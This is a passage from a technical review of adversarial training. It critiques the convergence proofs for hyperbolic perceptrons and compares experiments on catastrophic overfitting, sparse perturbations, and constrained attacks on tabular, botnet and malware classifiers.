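None of this proves that adversarial gradient descent is slow. It leaves the polynomial rate unproved.

### When no adversarial examples remain

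Weber and colleagues use Danskin's theorem to justify a gradient step at the worst-case points. For a linear classifier in the Lorentz model and a strictly decreasing loss, the worst-case point is unique, so ties are not a problem. But the justification holds only at the exact worst-case point, and a poor guess of z0 in the CERT formula gives a different one.

The step also has to include every training point, because the robust loss averages over all of them. The printed algorithm includes them all, but the text restricts the set to points that change the label. The learner then averages the gradients over this set.

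Once every training point is on the correct side of the boundary and farther than α from it, no allowed perturbation changes a label, so the set is empty and the average over it is 0/0. With small random batches, this can happen earlier, whenever every point in a batch meets this condition.

The empty set also conflicts with the theorem's claimed margin. With γ = 1 and α = 0.25, the claimed margin is 0.97, but the update is undefined once the margin exceeds 0.25. With γ = 1, the claimed margin exceeds α for every budget α below about 0.77.

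Code that skips the update when the set is empty would stop with a margin above α. This guarantee is useful but differs from the theorem's. Keeping all the worst-case points, including those that don't change the label, gives the correct gradient of the robust loss and lets training continue.

### The hyperbolic perceptron

Weber and colleagues build their analysis on a hyperbolic version of the perceptron, an algorithm from the 1950s. The perceptron goes through the training points in turn and adds y times each misclassified point it finds to the weights. The hyperbolic version then divides the new weights v by √(−v*v) if this is less than 1, so that the boundary w*z = 0 still crosses the bowl. They claim that this version finds a separating classifier after O(1/sinh γ) mistakes. Chien and colleagues report that it fails to converge in practice and leave it out of their comparisons.

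The division can fail at the first step. In two dimensions, the proof starts with weights w = (0, 1, 0). If the first training point is x = (1, 0, 0), its score is zero, which counts as a mistake. If its label is +1, the new weights are (1, 1, 0), whose Minkowski product with themselves is 1 − 1 = 0, so the algorithm divides by zero. This x is the origin of the space, where the root of an embedded tree would lie.

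To argue that the division always works, they add three terms: w*w, which is at most −1; 2y(x*w), which is at most 0 after a mistake; and x*x, which is 1. The sum is at most zero, but they write that it is strictly below zero.

Starting at w = 0 is worse, because the first update gives v = yx, so v*v = 1 and the algorithm divides by √−1. The same paper's adversarial training algorithm prescribes this start, although its convergence theorem requires w*w < 0.

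The division is possible but unstable when a training point is close to the origin. For example, suppose x has label +1, lies 0.01 from the origin, and has a signed distance of −0.01 to the boundary of the starting weights. A single update multiplies the weights by about 7 and changes the signed distance of x to 2.6.

Even when every division works, the algorithm can move away from the solution. Take a positive training point (1.5, 0.5, −1) and a negative one (1.5, 0.5, 1). The weights (0, 0, 1) separate them with a margin of asinh(1) = 0.88, and the start (0, 1, 0) meets all the conditions of the theorem. The algorithm then produces:

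| Passes through the data | Weights | Score of the positive point | Score of the negative point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | (0, 1, −2) | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1, −4) | −4.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | (0, 1, −20) | −20.5 | 19.5 |

After the first pass, both points are misclassified, and each further pass makes both scores worse. Both points stay misclassified even if the weights are rescaled after every update.

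The cause is a sign. Adding a positive point x to the weights raises the score of x by x*x = 1, but it raises the score of any other point at distance D by cosh D, which is more than 1. Each correction therefore raises the scores of distant negative points more than the score of the point it corrects.

The published proof measures progress by the product w*w̄, where w̄ is a separating classifier with w̄*w̄ = −1. Each mistake raises this product by at least sinh γ. Because w̄*w̄ is negative, a rising product means the weights are moving away from w̄, as in the table. The proof then bounds the number of mistakes using the inequality −w*w̄ ≥ 1, which need not hold for such weights and fails at the start of the example, where w*w̄ = 0.

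The correct update uses the gradient of w*x with respect to w, which is (x0, −x1, …, −xd), not x. If the algorithm adds y times this gradient, it reaches the weights (0, 1, 2) after two updates and classifies both points correctly.

### A perceptron that converges

Chien and colleagues avoid the problem by working in the tangent space at a chosen point p, the flat space of all directions and speeds with which one can leave p. Their classifiers are the hyperplanes through p. They map each training point x to a vector that points from p along the geodesic to x. They choose the vector's length so that, for unit weights w, the signed distance from x to the hyperplane is the asinh of the ordinary dot product of w and the vector.

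The formula for the vector's length simplifies to sinh of the distance from p to x. If p is the lowest point of the hyperboloid, the vector is (x1, …, xd). The method is then the ordinary Euclidean perceptron on the Lorentz coordinates without x0. It starts at w = 0 and never divides by a Minkowski length.

The mistake bound follows from the Euclidean proof. Suppose some hyperplane through p separates the data with margin γ, and let ρ be the distance from p to the centre of the ball plus the largest distance from the centre to a training point. In these terms, the bound of Chien and colleagues becomes:

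number of updates ≤ (sinh ρ / sinh γ)²

Each update raises the dot product of the current weights with the separating unit vector by at least sinh γ. The squared length of the weights grows by at most sinh² ρ per update, because the algorithm updates only after a mistake. After k updates, the dot product is at least k sinh γ, while the length is at most √k sinh ρ. The dot product can't exceed the length, so k ≤ (sinh ρ / sinh γ)².

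For the two points on which the earlier algorithm failed, sinh ρ is 1.118 and sinh γ is 1 when p is the lowest point. The bound is 1.25, so the algorithm makes at most one update. The update after the first mistake gives w = (0.5, −1), which classifies both points correctly.

For small margins, sinh γ is close to γ, so the bound grows as 1/γ², as it does for the Euclidean perceptron. The faster rate of 1/sinh γ that Weber and colleagues present as an advantage of hyperbolic space has no valid proof. A drawback of the repair is that one has to find a point p on a separating hyperplane. Tabaghi and colleagues use a different technique to prove that a perceptron on product spaces converges in a finite number of steps.

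The same argument covers an exact adversary with a budget α below γ. The learner now updates on any misclassified point within the budget of a training point. Such a point lies at most ρ + α from p, and the separating hyperplane still classifies it correctly with a margin of at least γ − α. Therefore:

number of updates ≤ (sinh(ρ + α) / sinh(γ − α))²

When the updates stop, no allowed perturbation produces a wrong label, so the margin exceeds α. For the two example points and a budget of 0.5, the updates stop after at most 27. As the budget approaches γ, the guaranteed margin approaches the largest possible for a hyperplane through p, but the bound on the number of updates grows without limit.

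## Training experiments with exact, inexact and invalid perturbations

The convergence proofs assume that every training round uses an exact worst-case perturbation. In practice, solvers often fail to find one, especially when the classifier is a neural network. An experiment could measure how this affects training by comparing two classifiers trained with the same data, loss, budget and schedule but different solvers for the perturbations. Few experiments isolate the solver in this way. Some also change the budget or the loss, and others change the attack only after training.

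### Linear classifiers in hyperbolic space

Weber and colleagues tested adversarial training on two classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The data had 1,648 positive and 1,287 negative examples. They embedded each image as a leaf of ImageNet's label tree, so its position depended on its place in the tree and not on its pixels. The classifier therefore had to separate two branches of the tree.

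The experiments used a linear classifier trained on a hyperbolic hinge loss, with a constant step size of 0.01 and budgets of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The perturbations came from the binary search described earlier, and every training point whose label did not change was ignored. Both the margin and the robust loss rose as the budget grew.

Robust loss is expected to rise with the budget. The rule for ignoring points may explain why the margin also grows. As the previous section showed, under this rule the learner has no points left to train on once the margin exceeds the budget α. With exact perturbations, a run with budget 1 can keep learning until its margin is about 1, while a run with budget 0.25 can do so only until its margin is about 0.25. If a solver always moved inputs only 80% as far, these limits would fall to about 0.8 and 0.2, and the margin would still grow with the budget.

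In the run with budget 0, no label can change, so the learner must have used the original training points, including those that the other runs ignored. None of the five runs uses exact worst-case points for comparison, so the experiment shows an effect of the whole procedure but doesn't isolate the solver's contribution.

Weber and colleagues also compared hyperbolic and Euclidean embeddings of 1,000 images from two larger branches. The hyperbolic classifier made no test errors with eight dimensions, while Euclidean logistic regression performed poorly even with 16. The comparison supports using hyperbolic space for tree-like data, but it does not test solvers.

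### Attacks on hyperbolic networks

van Spengler and colleagues attacked trained networks and did no adversarial training. Besides the one-step attack along a geodesic, they define an iterative version. At each step, it follows the geodesic in the direction of the current loss gradient, then projects the result back onto the budget. This projection has a closed form. In the Lorentz model, if the new point z is at distance D > α from the original input x, the nearest allowed point is:

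(sinh(D − α) x + sinh(α) z) / sinh(D)

This point lies on the geodesic from x to z at distance α from x, so its distance to z is D − α. By the triangle inequality, no allowed point can be closer to z.

The experiments tested the attacks on Poincaré ResNets, hyperbolic versions of a common type of image network. These networks first map the three colour values of each pixel to a point in three-dimensional hyperbolic space, here with curvature −0.1. On CIFAR-10, the hyperbolic networks were 86.2% accurate with 20 layers and 87.5% with 32, compared with 84.9% and 86.0% for the Euclidean ones.

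Under the ordinary one-step attack, the two 20-layer networks performed similarly, but the 32-layer hyperbolic network was noticeably more robust than the 32-layer Euclidean one. A ten-step attack gave almost the same results. This agreement is consistent with the networks being nearly linear within the budget, but it doesn't show that either attack found the worst case, because they could both miss the same weak points.

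The networks also made different mistakes under attack. The hyperbolic ones often misclassified dogs as cats, while the Euclidean ones often misclassified trucks as ships. The printed formulas for this comparison use the hyperbolic network's predictions in both terms, which would make every difference zero. Switching to the geodesic attack on the hyperbolic networks barely changed the results. Van Spengler and colleagues conclude that the two geometries lead networks to learn different patterns.

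The comparison of attacks holds the network fixed, so it isolates the effect of the attack, but it could hardly have shown a large difference. The geodesic attack still had a Euclidean budget, measured on the original image, and the ordinary gradient step already solves the linearised problem exactly for that budget. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the mild curvature turns the geodesic step at most about 16° away from the ordinary one. To first order, the geodesic step therefore raises the loss by at least 96% as much as the ordinary step does.

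Their earlier four-class test in the hyperbolic plane did use a hyperbolic budget, and the choice of path mattered more in that test. The geodesic attack seemed stronger when the gradient pointed towards the origin, and the straight-line attack seemed stronger when the gradient pointed away from it.

Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022), in *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, follow a different kind of geodesic. They measure distance by how much the network's output probabilities change, but keep the budget Euclidean. An earlier one-step attack moves the input in the direction that changes the outputs fastest. Their attack uses part of the budget for such a step, recomputes the direction at the new point, and uses the rest for a second step. On MNIST, it fooled the network more often than the one-step attack at every budget. Like van Spengler and colleagues, they vary only the attack,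 not the training, although they suggest that their attack could be used for training.

### Better attacks on networks trained with weaker ones

Training against one attack can leave a network vulnerable to stronger ones. In the moved-mass experiments described earlier, MNIST networks trained against the original Wasserstein attack lost much of their accuracy under the stronger attacks of Hu and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues.

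In both cases only the attack changes, not the trained network, so the drop in accuracy shows how far the original attack overstated the network's robustness, but not how robust the network would have become with better perturbations during training. Hu and colleagues also changed the gradient step and the brightness limit, so we can't attribute their result to a more accurate projection alone.

An inexact solver can do more harm in training than in testing, because the network can adapt to the solver's blind spots.

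### Catastrophic overfitting

The adversarial training method that needs the least computation uses the linear formula once per input, with the loss gradient in place of the weights. For an ℓ∞ budget, this is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. During FGSM training, the network's accuracy against iterative attacks can suddenly fall to almost zero, even though it continues to resist one-step attacks. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

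A single feature is enough to show how the training loss can hide the problem. Suppose a network with a budget of 1 has learned the following score for an input with label +1, where δ is the perturbation:

score = 1 − 4δ + 12 max(0, δ − 0.5)

| Perturbation δ | Score | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 1 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 (worst case) | −1 | 1.31 |
| 1 (one-step attack) | 3 | 0.05 |

At the original input, the score falls as δ rises, so the one-step attack moves to δ = 1. It skips the worst-case point and reaches a point where the loss is lower than without an attack. The perturbation is valid but inexact, and training on it reinforces a score that first falls and then rises above its original value as δ increases.

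Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, argue that the loss becomes convex around the training points within a few epochs, or passes through the data. If the loss were convex over the whole budget, it would lie above its tangents, so the one-step attack would raise it by at least ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The attack could then never lower the loss, so a network that has collapsed in the way the table shows can't have a convex loss over the whole budget. Their plots of convex losses come from runs with their own training method, which is meant to prevent the collapse.

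### Four ways to choose the training perturbation

Mehouachi and Jabari trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of one-step perturbation. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

| Training method | Perturbation under the ℓ∞ budget | ε = 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | exact for the linear approximation | 61.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
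| RS-FGSM | within budget, inexact | 54.9% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | often over budget | 59.8% | 41.7% | 30.2% | 22.5% |
| Adaptive ℓp | within budget, inexact | 62.1% | 42.4% | 32.1% | 25.9% |

RS-FGSM starts from random noise of up to ε, takes a full step and clips the result to the budget. If the gradient keeps its sign, this moves a pixel value by only 0.75ε on average. N-FGSM adds noise of up to 2ε and doesn't clip, so about half of the pixel changes exceed the budget. The adaptive method uses the ℓp formula from the linear case and chooses a finite p for each training image.

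At the larger budgets, training with the exact solution to the linear problem gives the worst network, while training with perturbations that violate the stated budget gives a much better one. The exact solution to the linear approximation can be far from the network's worst case. At 4/255, where no method collapses, FGSM does better than the weaker RS-FGSM, as expected.

Training with perturbations that exceed the budget lowers accuracy on ordinary images. At 8/255, the N-FGSM network was 74.7% accurate without an attack, compared with 79.8% for the adaptive method. The collapsed FGSM network was 84.9% accurate on ordinary images, so this measure did not reveal the collapse.

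The comparison changes little besides the training perturbation. It has no run with exact worst-case points, which nobody can compute efficiently for such a network, so it ranks only substitutes for the inner maximisation. The ranking also varies from run to run. In a second set of CIFAR-10 results, RS-FGSM had already collapsed at 8/255, with 0% accuracy under a weaker attack than AutoAttack, although its accuracy in the table above is 35.8%. Scores also depend on the test attack. At 8/255, the adaptive method scored 51.3% under a 50-step attack with ten restarts, nine points more than under AutoAttack.

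The collapse also happens on ImageNet, which has larger images. Under the 50-step attack, FGSM training gave 25.9% accuracy at 4/255 but only 0.08% at 6/255, where the adaptive method reached 19.8%. Mehouachi and Jabari took the FGSM figures from earlier work, so this comparison is less controlled than the one on CIFAR-10.

### Why a different norm may help

Mehouachi and Jabari found a trade-off when training with a fixed p. Low values such as 2 or 4 prevented the collapse but left only 20–40% accuracy under the 50-step attack at ε = 8/255. Values of 32 or more did better at first but then led to a collapse. The threshold for collapse was between about 16 and 32 on CIFAR-10, but training on CIFAR-100 already failed at 16.

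Lowering p changes both the direction and the size of the perturbation. If all d entries of the gradient are equally large, the ℓp formula moves every pixel value by ε/d^(1/p). CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so p = 32 moves each by 78% of ε, and p = 4 by only 13%. With ε = 8/255, the perturbation at p = 4 is about as large as an FGSM perturbation with a budget of 1/255, and FGSM didn't collapse even at 4/255. Training with low values of p may therefore have been stable because the perturbations were small. An FGSM run with a correspondingly smaller budget would help show whether the stability came from the size of the perturbations or their direction.

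Mehouachi and Jabari put the emphasis on direction. They propose that the collapse occurs when a few large entries dominate the gradient. To measure this, they adapt the participation ratio from quantum mechanics, which gives the effective number of entries in a gradient g:

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)²

PR₁ ranges from 1, when one entry dominates, to d, when all are equally large. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign vector is √(PR₁/d), so a concentrated gradient points in a very different direction from the FGSM step.

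For the gradient (10, 0.1, 0.1), PR₁ is 1.04 and the angle is 54°. FGSM moves all three features by ε, although the last two contribute only 2% of the expected rise in loss. With p = 4, the ℓp formula moves the first feature by almost ε and the others by 0.22ε. This keeps 98% of the expected rise with a perturbation that is 40% shorter in Euclidean length. The linear approximation is usually more reliable over a shorter distance, so this perturbation may be closer to the network's true worst case.

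The adaptive method is designed to make this trade by setting p for each image so that the angle between the perturbation and the gradient is a fraction β smaller than with FGSM. Mehouachi and Jabari used β = 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and β = 0.1 on CIFAR-100. If the gradient's entries followed a normal distribution, their approximate rule would give p ≈ 143 and p ≈ 16, respectively. With p ≈ 16, a typical pixel value changes by only 0.6ε, so smaller perturbations may explain part of the benefit here too.

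In the paper's plots, the participation ratio drops sharply just as the collapse begins. This fits the hypothesis, but the concentration could also be a symptom of the collapse, and the paper calls this part of the evidence preliminary. Runs of 200 epochs didn't collapse, although robustness slowly declined. The main text reports no collapse in any tested setting, but a table in the supplement lists one on CIFAR-100.

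The best one-step methods now have similar robust accuracy. Mehouachi and Jabari also ran their method in an independent benchmark that uses the same network and protocol for all methods, where training took 1.02 times as long as with FGSM. With a noisy start and an extra term that encourages consistent predictions, their method reached 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, within half a percentage point of the best one-step methods.

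### Sparse perturbations

Under an ℓ1 budget, the linear formula concentrates the perturbation on a few pixel values. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) cites earlier work that attributes catastrophic overfitting under ℓ1 to this sparsity. The network learns to resist sparse perturbations but stays vulnerable to denser ones. SLIDE misses some of these, but Croce and Hein's ℓ1 version of AutoAttack finds them. Fast-EG-ℓ1 addresses the problem by replacing the coordinate-wise step with one based on Euclidean geometry. As with ℓ∞, the remedy is to depart from the perturbation that the linear formula gives.

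Zhong and colleagues studied a budget on the number of changed pixels (an ℓ0 budget). They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with Sparse-AutoAttack, a combination of strong sparse attacks that could change 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels in any way. Under this test, networks trained with a one-step attack had 0.0% accuracy, and those trained with a 20-step attack had 36.2%.

The one-step attack's perturbations were scaled down to see what the attack had missed. The smaller perturbations would have revealed a weak point partway along the original perturbation, as in the one-feature example.

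| Perturbation | Accuracy of the network trained with one step |
|---|---|
| none | 77.5% |
| one-step, scaled to 20% | 69.1% |
| one-step, full size | 90.4% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 0.0% |

Accuracy under the one-step attack was at least 69% at every tested scale, although Sparse-AutoAttack made the network misclassify every image. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the one-step attack perturbs the wrong pixels. The network was also more accurate on images with the full one-step perturbation than on the original images, so it had adapted to the attack it was trained on.

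Using more steps does not by itself prevent the collapse. The 20-step training run stopped attacking an image as soon as the network misclassified it, so it returned a point where the loss may be far below its maximum. When Zhong and colleagues removed this early stopping in runs with a training budget of 40 pixels, the 20-step version also collapsed. The gap between 0.0% and 36.2% therefore reflects both the number of steps and the early stopping.

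They attribute the instability to a rugged training loss. A slight change in the weights can completely change the worst-case set of pixels, which makes the gradient jump. The possible jump is much larger under ℓ0 than under other budgets. With typical CIFAR-10 training budgets, two allowed perturbations of the same image can be up to 26.8 apart in Euclidean distance under ℓ0, compared with 6.9 under ℓ1, 3.5 under ℓ∞ and 1 under ℓ2.

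Measurements of the loss's curvature agree with this, but the comparison between norms is uneven. Zhong and colleagues used plain one-step training for the ℓ0 networks, but trained the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ networks with Fast-EG-ℓ1 and GradAlign, two methods designed to prevent the collapse. Only the ℓ0 networks collapsed, but the difference in training methods makes this weak evidence that the norm is responsible.

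To remedy this, they smooth the loss. They start from TRADES, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for how much the perturbation changes the network's predictions. They then add random noise to the images and replace the fixed labels with running averages of the network's past predictions. Each column of the results table keeps the training loss fixed and changes how the adversary finds the perturbations, which is the closest thing to a controlled test of the solver.

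| Perturbations during training | TRADES alone | With averaged labels and noise |
|---|---|---|
| One step, raising the cross-entropy loss | 31.0% | 63.0% |
| One step, raising the TRADES penalty | 55.4% | 62.6% |
| 20 steps, raising the cross-entropy loss | 61.7% | 65.5% |

With TRADES alone, the solver matters a lot. The adversary in the first row raises a different quantity from the one the learner tries to lower. Correcting this mismatch adds 24 points without any extra steps, and using 20 steps instead of one adds 31. With the smoother loss, correcting the mismatch makes almost no difference, and the extra steps add only 2.5 points while increasing training time from 50 minutes to 5 hours 22 minutes.

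## Studies on data with real feature constraints

Features in a table often depend on each other, so a change that is small in every norm can produce a record that could not exist. This rarely happens with small changes to images.

### Rules that a norm ignores

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, sort the rules for tabular data into four types:

- Boundaries limit single features, as the box does for images.
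- Type rules require a feature to be, for example, a whole number or one of several categories.
- Immutability rules list the features that an attacker can't change.
- Relationship rules link features. For example, the host name in a web address can't be longer than the whole address.

Rules about features are not enough for software, because an altered program must still run. A list of features can satisfy every written rule even if no working program has those features.

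*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a 2025 systematic review, found that 33 of 53 studies considered immutable features. It warns that incomplete rules can let invalid examples through.

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for data used to detect botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Total bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. Suppose a botnet record with label +1 has 2 connections of 3 kilobytes each. The classifier has weights (2, 1, −1) and no offset, and the adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of 1.

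| Record | Connections | kB per connection | Total kB | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Norm formula | 1 | 2 | 7 | −3 |
| Norm formula, total recomputed | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Worst possible record | 2 | 3.5 | 7 | 0.5 |

The norm formula changes the label, but the resulting record is invalid because one connection of 2 kB can't carry 7 kB. Recomputing the total fixes this, but the record then exceeds the budget and its score is higher than before the attack. Finding the exact solution requires checking each possible number of connections. No valid record with one connection is within the budget. The lowest score is 0.5 with two connections and 1.33 with three, so no valid record within the budget changes the label.

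*Phantomware* (2026) makes the same point about malware, where there may be no variant that both keeps its function and evades the detector. A worst-case point may also not exist under the rule language of Simonetto and colleagues, which allows strict inequalities. These can exclude the worst-case value of a continuous feature, just as a strict budget does.

### What impossible records could do in training

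In linear classifiers, impossible training records can either waste capacity and lower accuracy on ordinary data, as some researchers expect, or provide extra regularisation with little effort, as others hope.

The possible records within a norm budget are a subset of the norm ball, so the robust loss over the ball is an upper bound on the robust loss over those records. A classifier that resists the norm adversary therefore also resists a realistic adversary with the same budget, which supports the regularisation view.

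A classifier loses accuracy when it ignores useful features that no real attacker can change. In the earlier Gaussian example with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones, the best classifier against an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 used only the strong feature. If the weak features are immutable, that classifier still has an error of 3.6% under attack, whereas a classifier with weights proportional to the means has an error of only 0.4%. The strong-feature classifier also makes more errors without an attack.

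### Text, botnets and malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on unrealistic examples protects against realistic attacks. Training on unrealistic examples would be more practical, because the realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to generate an example. The table gives accuracy under a realistic attack after three kinds of training.

| Task | Ordinary training | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
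|---|---|---|---|
| Text: film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Text: offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Text: news topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet: Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

In the text experiments, the realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. The unrealistic one, DeepWordBug, changes single characters, such as turning "poorly" into "pKorly". A spelling checker filtered out 87% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7% of TextFooler's. Training on the misspelt text helped somewhat, but less than training on synonyms, even when extended from 5 epochs to 20. On offensive tweets, training on misspellings lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.9 points and training on synonyms by 2.6, but on film reviews synonyms lowered it more.

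**Botnets.** The realistic attack, FENCE, updates related features together so that they still satisfy the feature constraints. None of the examples from ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) satisfied these constraints, yet training on those examples gave full protection against FENCE, according to the paper's table (the text gives slightly lower figures). Both attacks had the same Euclidean budget, so the upper-bound argument applies, although neither is guaranteed to find the worst case. Both also changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443.

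The impossible records produced by PGD did little harm to ordinary performance either. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a detector ranks botnet traffic above normal traffic, fell by at most 1.2 points out of 100 with PGD and by up to 8.1 with FENCE. But this PGD attack stopped as soon as it changed a label, and its perturbations were smaller on average, so the difference may be due to the size of the perturbations rather than their realism.

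In the malware experiments, the realistic attack was AIMED, which edits program files and runs them in an isolated environment to check that they still work. Only training on AIMED's own examples helped against it. Dyrmishi and colleagues also trained with MoEvA2, a genetic search on the features, with and without the written rules. All the examples generated with the rules satisfied them, compared with 2% of those generated without. This is the closest the study comes to a controlled test of the rules, and they made almost no difference. Accuracy under AIMED was 75.8% with rules and 75.4% without, and ordinary accuracy was 90.6% and 90.7%.

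Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the failure to the direction and size of the perturbations. The cosine similarity between the feature-based perturbations and AIMED's averaged only 0.39, compared with 0.88 or more between PGD's and FENCE's on the botnet data. AIMED also moved files much farther on average, so its examples could lie well outside the region covered in training. That average may be misleading, though. The paper reports a mean relative distance of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 629 for MoEvA2, and a mean of 42 with a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED. The two standard deviations are probably swapped, in which case a few extreme files dominate AIMED's average.

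### A game with a limited adversary

Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, limit how much an adversary may change the meaning of a text. They model spam filtering as a game with two levels:

1. The learner chooses the weights w of a logistic classifier, to minimise its loss on fixed data plus its loss on the adversary's data.
2. The adversary sees w and changes m examples to minimise the logistic loss with the labels swapped. The cosine of the angle between each changed example and its original must be at least δ.

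BERT, a language model, represents each text as an embedding. In one example, a spam email warns that the reader's account has been compromised. Rewording it to say that the account is in danger gives a cosine similarity of 0.992 to the original and a loss of 0.869 for the adversary. A string of random letters has a similarity of only 0.735 but a lower loss of 0.443, so an adversary with no limit would choose the random letters. Requiring a similarity of at least δ = 0.9 rules them out. But this limit can't guarantee that the adversary's vector corresponds to any real email, a problem that also arose with kernel feature spaces.

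An earlier model of this kind required the adversary's best response to be unique. Benfield and colleagues allow several best responses and assume that the adversary chooses the one that harms the learner most. With their logistic losses, however, this assumption does not affect the learner's loss, because all the best responses for an example have the same score and therefore the same loss. The choice affects only the gradient, as in the counterexample to the corollary of Danskin's theorem.

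A bigger difficulty is that a best answer usually doesn't exist, because the cosine limits a vector's direction but not its length. If some allowed direction scores on the wrong side of the boundary, the adversary can keep lowering its loss by lengthening the vector. If every allowed direction scores on the correct side, the adversary gains by shrinking the vector towards zero, where the cosine is undefined. A best answer exists only in borderline cases, such as when the most harmful allowed direction lies exactly on the boundary.

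The proof that there are several optimal perturbations assumes that an optimal perturbation exists when the adversary is unrestricted, which is false for the logistic loss with nonzero weights. Rescaling every embedding to length 1 would fix this. The cosine-similarity limits used in the experiments, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, would then correspond to budgets of about 26°, 8° and 2.6° on a sphere, and the spherical formula would give the exact worst case.

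Benfield and colleagues trained on the earliest 2,000 texts in each of two collections, one of emails and one of Amazon reviews, and tested on later years. Both games, with and without the limit, beat ordinary logistic regression in every test year. The limit improved the best results only slightly but made performance much more consistent across 100 random starting points. The plotted results for the game with the limit use the best of 12 settings for each test year, which favours it over logistic regression.

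The loosest limit, δ = 0.9, consistently gave the lowest median performance, which supports the view that unrealistic examples harm a classifier. But a tighter limit also kept performance closer to that of ordinary logistic regression, so some of the consistency may come from a weaker adversary rather than more realistic data.

### Attacks and benchmarks for tabular data

Simonetto and colleagues built two attacks that account for the rules. The first, CAPGD, takes gradient steps on the loss minus a penalty for broken rules. After each step, it recomputes features that other features determine, such as the total in the botnet record. In the update as printed, this repair comes after the projection onto the budget, so the repaired record may exceed the budget. The second, CAA, runs CAPGD and then tries a slower genetic search on the examples that CAPGD failed to change.

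On a dataset of phishing addresses, the TabTransformer network correctly identified 93.6% of phishing examples without an attack. An older gradient attack with the same kind of penalty lowered this only to 91.9%, but CAPGD lowered it to 10.9% and CAA to 8.9%. The scoring counts invalid outputs as correctly classified, so an attack that often produces them makes a network look robust.

A more extensive search can also reveal weaknesses. On botnet data, CAPGD did not lower the accuracy of any of the five networks, but CAA lowered one network's accuracy from 96.1% to zero. Two others, RLN and VIME, still had 94.0% and 40.8% accuracy after CAA ran 100 rounds of genetic search, but both fell to zero after 1,000 rounds.

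Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, extended the evaluation to more than 200 models and five datasets. With ordinary training, a model's accuracy under attacks that ignored the feature constraints did not predict its accuracy under attacks that followed them. They conclude that ignoring the constraints overestimates robustness. An exact adversary that ignored the constraints would underestimate it, because it would have more points to choose from. The overestimate must therefore come from how the attacks work or how the benchmark scores them.

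*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses CAPGD and CAA to attack models that classify records using labelled examples given as context, and proposes a defence that changes this context. *FraudBench* (2026) builds on TabularBench for financial data and measures how conclusions about robustness depend on the evaluation protocol.

Simonetto and colleagues also trained networks on examples from ordinary PGD, which does not enforce the relationships between features. On phishing addresses, this training had both a benefit and a drawback. Robust accuracy here is accuracy on phishing examples under CAA, and overall accuracy is accuracy on both phishing and legitimate addresses without an attack.

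| Network | Overall accuracy, ordinary → adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 94.0% → 93.1% | 8.9% → 56.7% |
| RLN | 94.5% → 93.3% | 10.8% → 56.2% |
| VIME | 92.8% → 92.5% | 49.5% → 69.8% |
| STG | 92.0% → 86.2% | 58.0% → 90.0% |
| TabNet | 94.6% → 70.0% | 11.0% → 91.8% |

The first three networks support the regularisation view, since they gained 20 to 48 points of robust accuracy and lost at most 1.2 points of overall accuracy. TabNet has the highest robust accuracy, but largely because it labels most addresses as phishing, including about 59% of legitimate ones. Robust accuracy doesn't count these false positives because CAA attacks only phishing examples.

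After adversarial training on loan data, TabNet never predicted that a borrower would default, so its robust accuracy was zero. Its overall accuracy was still 80%, because about 80% of borrowers repaid their loans.

These failures fit the view that impossible examples use up a network's capacity, but they don't establish it. Simonetto and colleagues did not train the same networks on valid examples with perturbations of the same size, so the cause could instead be the size of the perturbations or unstable training.
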